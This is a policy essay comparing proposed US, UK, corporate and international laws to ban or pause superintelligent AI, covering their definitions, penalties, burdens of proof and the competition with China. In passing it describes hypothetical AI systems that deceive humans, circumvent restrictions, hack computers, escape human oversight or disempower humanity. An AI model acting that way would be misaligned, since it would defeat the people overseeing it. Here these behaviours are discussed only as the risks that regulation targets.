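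Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

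The first definition, in the summary, is much wider than the one in the 2025 preamble, because it includes a system that only equals people at many things, which falls far short of the preamble's definition. The Associated Press received the bill before other news organisations. Its report, published by Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), describes the test as exceeding human cognitive ability and leaves out "match". The difference matters because AI models already match people at many tasks.

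The ban also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Del Schlangen writes in Reason that the first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and that another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Internal use counts as deployment, so a company couldn't keep such a system for its own research.

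An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors wouldn't always have to prove intent.

The pause on advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. A board of AI experts would advise the department, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

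The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement on superintelligence itself, because scientists couldn't lift the ban without Congress even if they all agreed. For systems short of superintelligence, the bill replaces broad scientific consensus with advice from a board, and officials could end the pause without asking the public. Treating the two differently is reasonable, since few people would want a referendum on every new model. But in practice the department would decide which advanced systems it could approve and which were illegal, so much would depend on the board, whose members might come from the industry or get research funding from it.

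### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group worked with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and sees a British ban as the first step to an international agreement. The draft, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections and is more precise than anything else on the subject except perhaps the treaty proposals.

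The drafters define superintelligence as any AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because the definition is based on danger, a system that could disable the police might qualify even if a more intelligent one that could only prove theorems would not. Courts are used to judging threats to national security, so they might find this definition easier to apply than one that compares a system with all humans at all tasks. But a developer may discover that a system can subvert a government only after it has done so.

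The drafters therefore try to catch developers earlier, by regulating what they call precursors:

- *Resources*, chiefly computing power. The Home Secretary could require large providers to keep records of who uses it and for what.
- *Skills*, namely cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving them.
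- *Accelerants*, chiefly automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself.

Developing a superintelligence would be an offence whether a person did it intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. If someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently, but ignoring the prescribed precautions would be enough unless there was evidence to the contrary.

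People accused of intentional development couldn't defend themselves by saying that they had meant to produce benefits or had followed a voluntary code for limiting the risk. Ruling out the second defense would be hard on AI companies, whose safety policies are mostly voluntary codes. It is also the most direct answer to self-certification in any of these texts.

A person could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. A company with a turnover of £40 billion could therefore pay up to £4 billion, plus about £5.5 million a day. The court would also order the destruction of the model.

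Some of the smaller provisions address problems that the He Jiankui case exposed. The draft includes secure channels and legal protection for whistleblowers, which would have helped Matthew Porteus in 2018. Inspectors could test a model without the company watching, so the company couldn't train its next model to pass the test. The drafting is uneven, though. The penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence under section 13(7), which covers reviewing paperwork, but the offence is in section 13(9).

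The draft contains no conditions for lifting the ban and doesn't mention scientific consensus or public buy-in. Its nearest equivalent to scientific review is a "precautionary assessment". At least every six months, the Home Secretary must use this assessment to explain to Parliament which dangers the precautions address and why they go no further than necessary. This resembles the regular review in the 2015 statement, but the Home Secretary could use it only to adjust the precautions, not to lift the ban.

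More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government called the bill the wrong approach and that its second reading was set for 13 November. Figueiredo (2026) found in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was still open to narrower measures on national security. Out-Law News pointed out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this kind rarely become law, and Sobel presents this one mainly as a way to force the government to take the threat seriously.

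ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* offers another legal definition of superintelligence, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would apparently have to be capable of all three. S. 2938, a milder American bill of 2025, would set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, the programme would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The same system could therefore be legal under one definition, criminal under another and grounds for nationalisation under a third.

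### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic agreed to rewrite another part, which would have overridden some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

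Anthropic's draft reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 statement. Under the statement, development stays prohibited until scientists agree that it will be safe, whereas the draft lets a company go ahead until the government proves that it is dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with a new model, the company could continue under the draft but not under the statement. The word "imminent" makes the government's case even harder to prove, because a model that could help to build an uncontrollable successor in two years might be catastrophic without being an imminent risk.

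Making the government prove its claims is defensible, because officials can be wrong or can use a vague power against a company they dislike, and a judge provides some protection. American law usually requires the government to justify stopping people from doing what they want. Drugs are an exception, because their makers must show that they are "safe and effective" before selling them, and Sanders borrowed that phrase for his moratorium.

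But shifting the burden of proof isn't enough. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the company can go ahead whether the government has to prove the model will escape or the company has to prove it won't, because the chance of safety is 90%. The model is stopped only if the company has to meet a standard above 90%, such as 99.9%. The 2025 statement's requirement of broad scientific consensus is valuable partly because it implies a high standard. Most of the bills that put the burden on developers let a regulator set the standard.

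### An international prohibition

Scher and colleagues quote the 2025 conditions at the start of their draft agreement and then replace them with rules that inspectors could check. Developers could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval. They would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² operations and the upper limit of 10²⁴.

The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Otherwise, a company could split a forbidden training run among many small sites. Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the same limit, so the agreement would restrict some research too.

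The halt is meant to last until people can develop AI without catastrophic risk, and the executive council could change the rules. Scientific progress is still a condition, at least in spirit, but public buy-in no longer is. The drafters acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, but they think a race would be worse.

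### The Institute's own demands

The Future of Life Institute also left out the two conditions when it responded to the UN debates of September 2026. Aguirre demanded that every country immediately introduce licences requiring companies to guarantee, both before development and before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. He wanted companies to be liable for harm, executives to be criminally liable for serious harm, and governments to shut out companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

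The September statement was a short reaction to a week of speeches, so it doesn't show that the institute had abandoned its 2025 statement. The September demands are also more useful to a minister than the 30 words of 2025, because a minister can write licensing into law but can't create a consensus that way. But any company that meets the criteria can get a licence, so the public would have no ground for refusing one that did. A licensing system could operate under a ban on superintelligence, but the September statement doesn't mention a ban. Legislators are unlikely to restore the condition of public support if the institute itself leaves it out when speaking to governments.

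### The texts side by side

| | What it restricts | What ends the restriction | Who decides | Who must prove their case | Is the public asked? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US budget provision, since 2015 | FDA review of germline trials | Congress stops renewing it | Congress | Nobody; applications don't count | No |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | Editing intended to change descendants | Amendment of the treaty | Member countries | Whoever wants the amendment | Debate required, but not agreement |
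| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building AI data centres | New laws that expressly end it | Congress | Whoever wants to end it | Only local people, about later sites |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Nothing short of repeal | Congress | Prosecutors | No |
| The same bill: pause | Other advanced AI | New department running, rules issued | The department, with expert advice | Developers seeking approval | No |
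| ControlAI's draft | Superintelligence, automated AI research, gains in dangerous skills | Nothing short of repeal | Parliament; Home Secretary for details | Prosecutors, helped by presumptions | No |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Individual models | Decided case by case | A court | The government | No |
| Draft international agreement | Large training runs, some research | Risks brought under control | Executive council | Developers seeking approval | No |
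| The Institute's September demands | Unlicensed systems, recursive self-improvement | A licence; no end to the halt | National regulators | Developers | No |

None of the AI texts makes either of the 2025 conditions legally binding. An innocent explanation is that a judge would struggle to decide whether buy-in was "strong". But legislators could have kept the conditions in a workable form, for example by requiring a named scientific body to report that the first was met before Congress could hold a separate vote on the second. A later Congress could repeal such a requirement too, but would have to do so openly.

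### Traits that present systems already have

Schlangen's main objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is that it would outlaw AI that people already use. He cites the sponsors' own press release, where they warn that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. He also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. It is debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that automate research, with no such qualification.

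Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. That doesn't answer Schlangen, who was writing about the most advanced systems. A better reply is that the sponsors mean to stop the leading models of 2026 because they think those models are already dangerous. The department's duty to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that the sponsors would rather companies remove those capabilities than delete every model.

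But Schlangen is right about the wording. Nearly any chatbot can deceive a human, so a literal ban on possessing such a system would make many ordinary businesses criminals. Prosecutors would presumably leave them alone, but a law that nearly everyone breaks gives officials too much choice about whom to punish. ControlAI's draft largely avoids this problem because it targets improvement rather than possession. A company could keep a model that was already good at hacking but would have to take precautions against making the next one materially better. The draft also counts only what a system can do with little or no human direction.

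Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the Congress that meets in January 2027, partly because Republicans might support it. A narrow bill would be easier to pass and harder to ridicule. Schlangen notes that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, so the drafters would have to start with a definition. Casar said the restriction would last "until we have better control on the situation", which is a third version of the safety condition and much weaker than broad scientific consensus.

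### Competition with China

The most common argument against a national ban is that China would build superintelligence first. Donald Trump told the UN in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt, but they partly agree with this argument: they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Without global enforcement, even an agreement between the two countries would gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

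Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through diplomacy and export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. When critics said a mandatory pause should wait for such an agreement, Casar answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He's right about other industries, but few of them could give a rival country a decisive military advantage.

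The deeper disagreement is about what the winner would get. If superintelligence obeys whoever builds it, being second could be disastrous, and a pause that lets China win would be a serious mistake. If nobody can control it, building it first only brings the disaster sooner. Sobel takes the second view, and told Parliament that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", so a country that built one would lose its sovereignty rather than strengthen it. Scientific consensus would help most here, because a government that trusted scientists' finding that superintelligence was uncontrollable would have much less reason to race.

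The data centre bill takes a cruder approach. It would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those it requires in the United States. This would certainly restrict China. But comparable laws would have to cover workers and the environment as well as safety, so the bill might also cut off allies that agreed with Sanders about superintelligence but not about subsidies. An American government would need those allies for a worldwide ban.

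Some people in the industry support a ban despite the competition. Fortune quotes two who favour the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors to Roll Call but preferred a "more measured approach". He had earlier called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Such a deal would weaken the competition argument against a ban more than any clause in an American bill could.

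### Is a legislature's vote public buy-in?

Supporters of these bills could say that the text doesn't need to include the public condition, because elected representatives would decide when to lift the ban. This argument has some merit, since voters can remove legislators who ignore them, and no body has a better claim than a legislature to act for a whole country.

The 2025 statement requires public buy-in only for lifting the prohibition, so a vote to impose the ban would not show whether that condition had been met. The relevant vote would be the one to repeal the ban, and it could pass without much public support. The 26 least populous American states hold a majority of Senate seats with less than a fifth of the population. In Britain, Labour won 63% of the seats in the Commons in 2024 with 34% of the vote.

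Legislators also vote on many things at once. Congress has renewed the ban on germline trials year after year, but as a few lines in a large funding law, so the renewals don't show that Americans have reached a consensus about modifying embryos. A repeal of a superintelligence ban could pass the same way, attached to a defence budget.

Election promises can also be too general to show that voters consented to a particular law. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) presents a British ban on pursuing superintelligence as a way to "deliver on the promise we made to the British public". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. That is a mandate for some kind of regulation, but someone who voted for it might have been surprised to get a ban, and just as surprised if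 a later government used the same promise to license superintelligence.

Britain's decision on nuclear genome transfer is a more encouraging example. The fertility regulator consulted the public first, and in February 2015 MPs held a free vote on this specific technique, approving it by 382 to 128 (75%). Other countries had no say, which would be a far more serious objection if the decision were about superintelligence. Within one country, though, such a vote is decent evidence of buy-in, because the MPs knew what they were voting on and hadn't traded their votes for something else.

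A law banning superintelligence could make the ban as hard to lift as Sweden's constitution is to amend. Sweden's parliament must pass the same amendment twice, with a general election in between, so voters have a chance to stop it. Under a similar rule, a company that wanted to build superintelligence would need to keep the public's support through an election campaign, and its opponents would have time to examine its plans.
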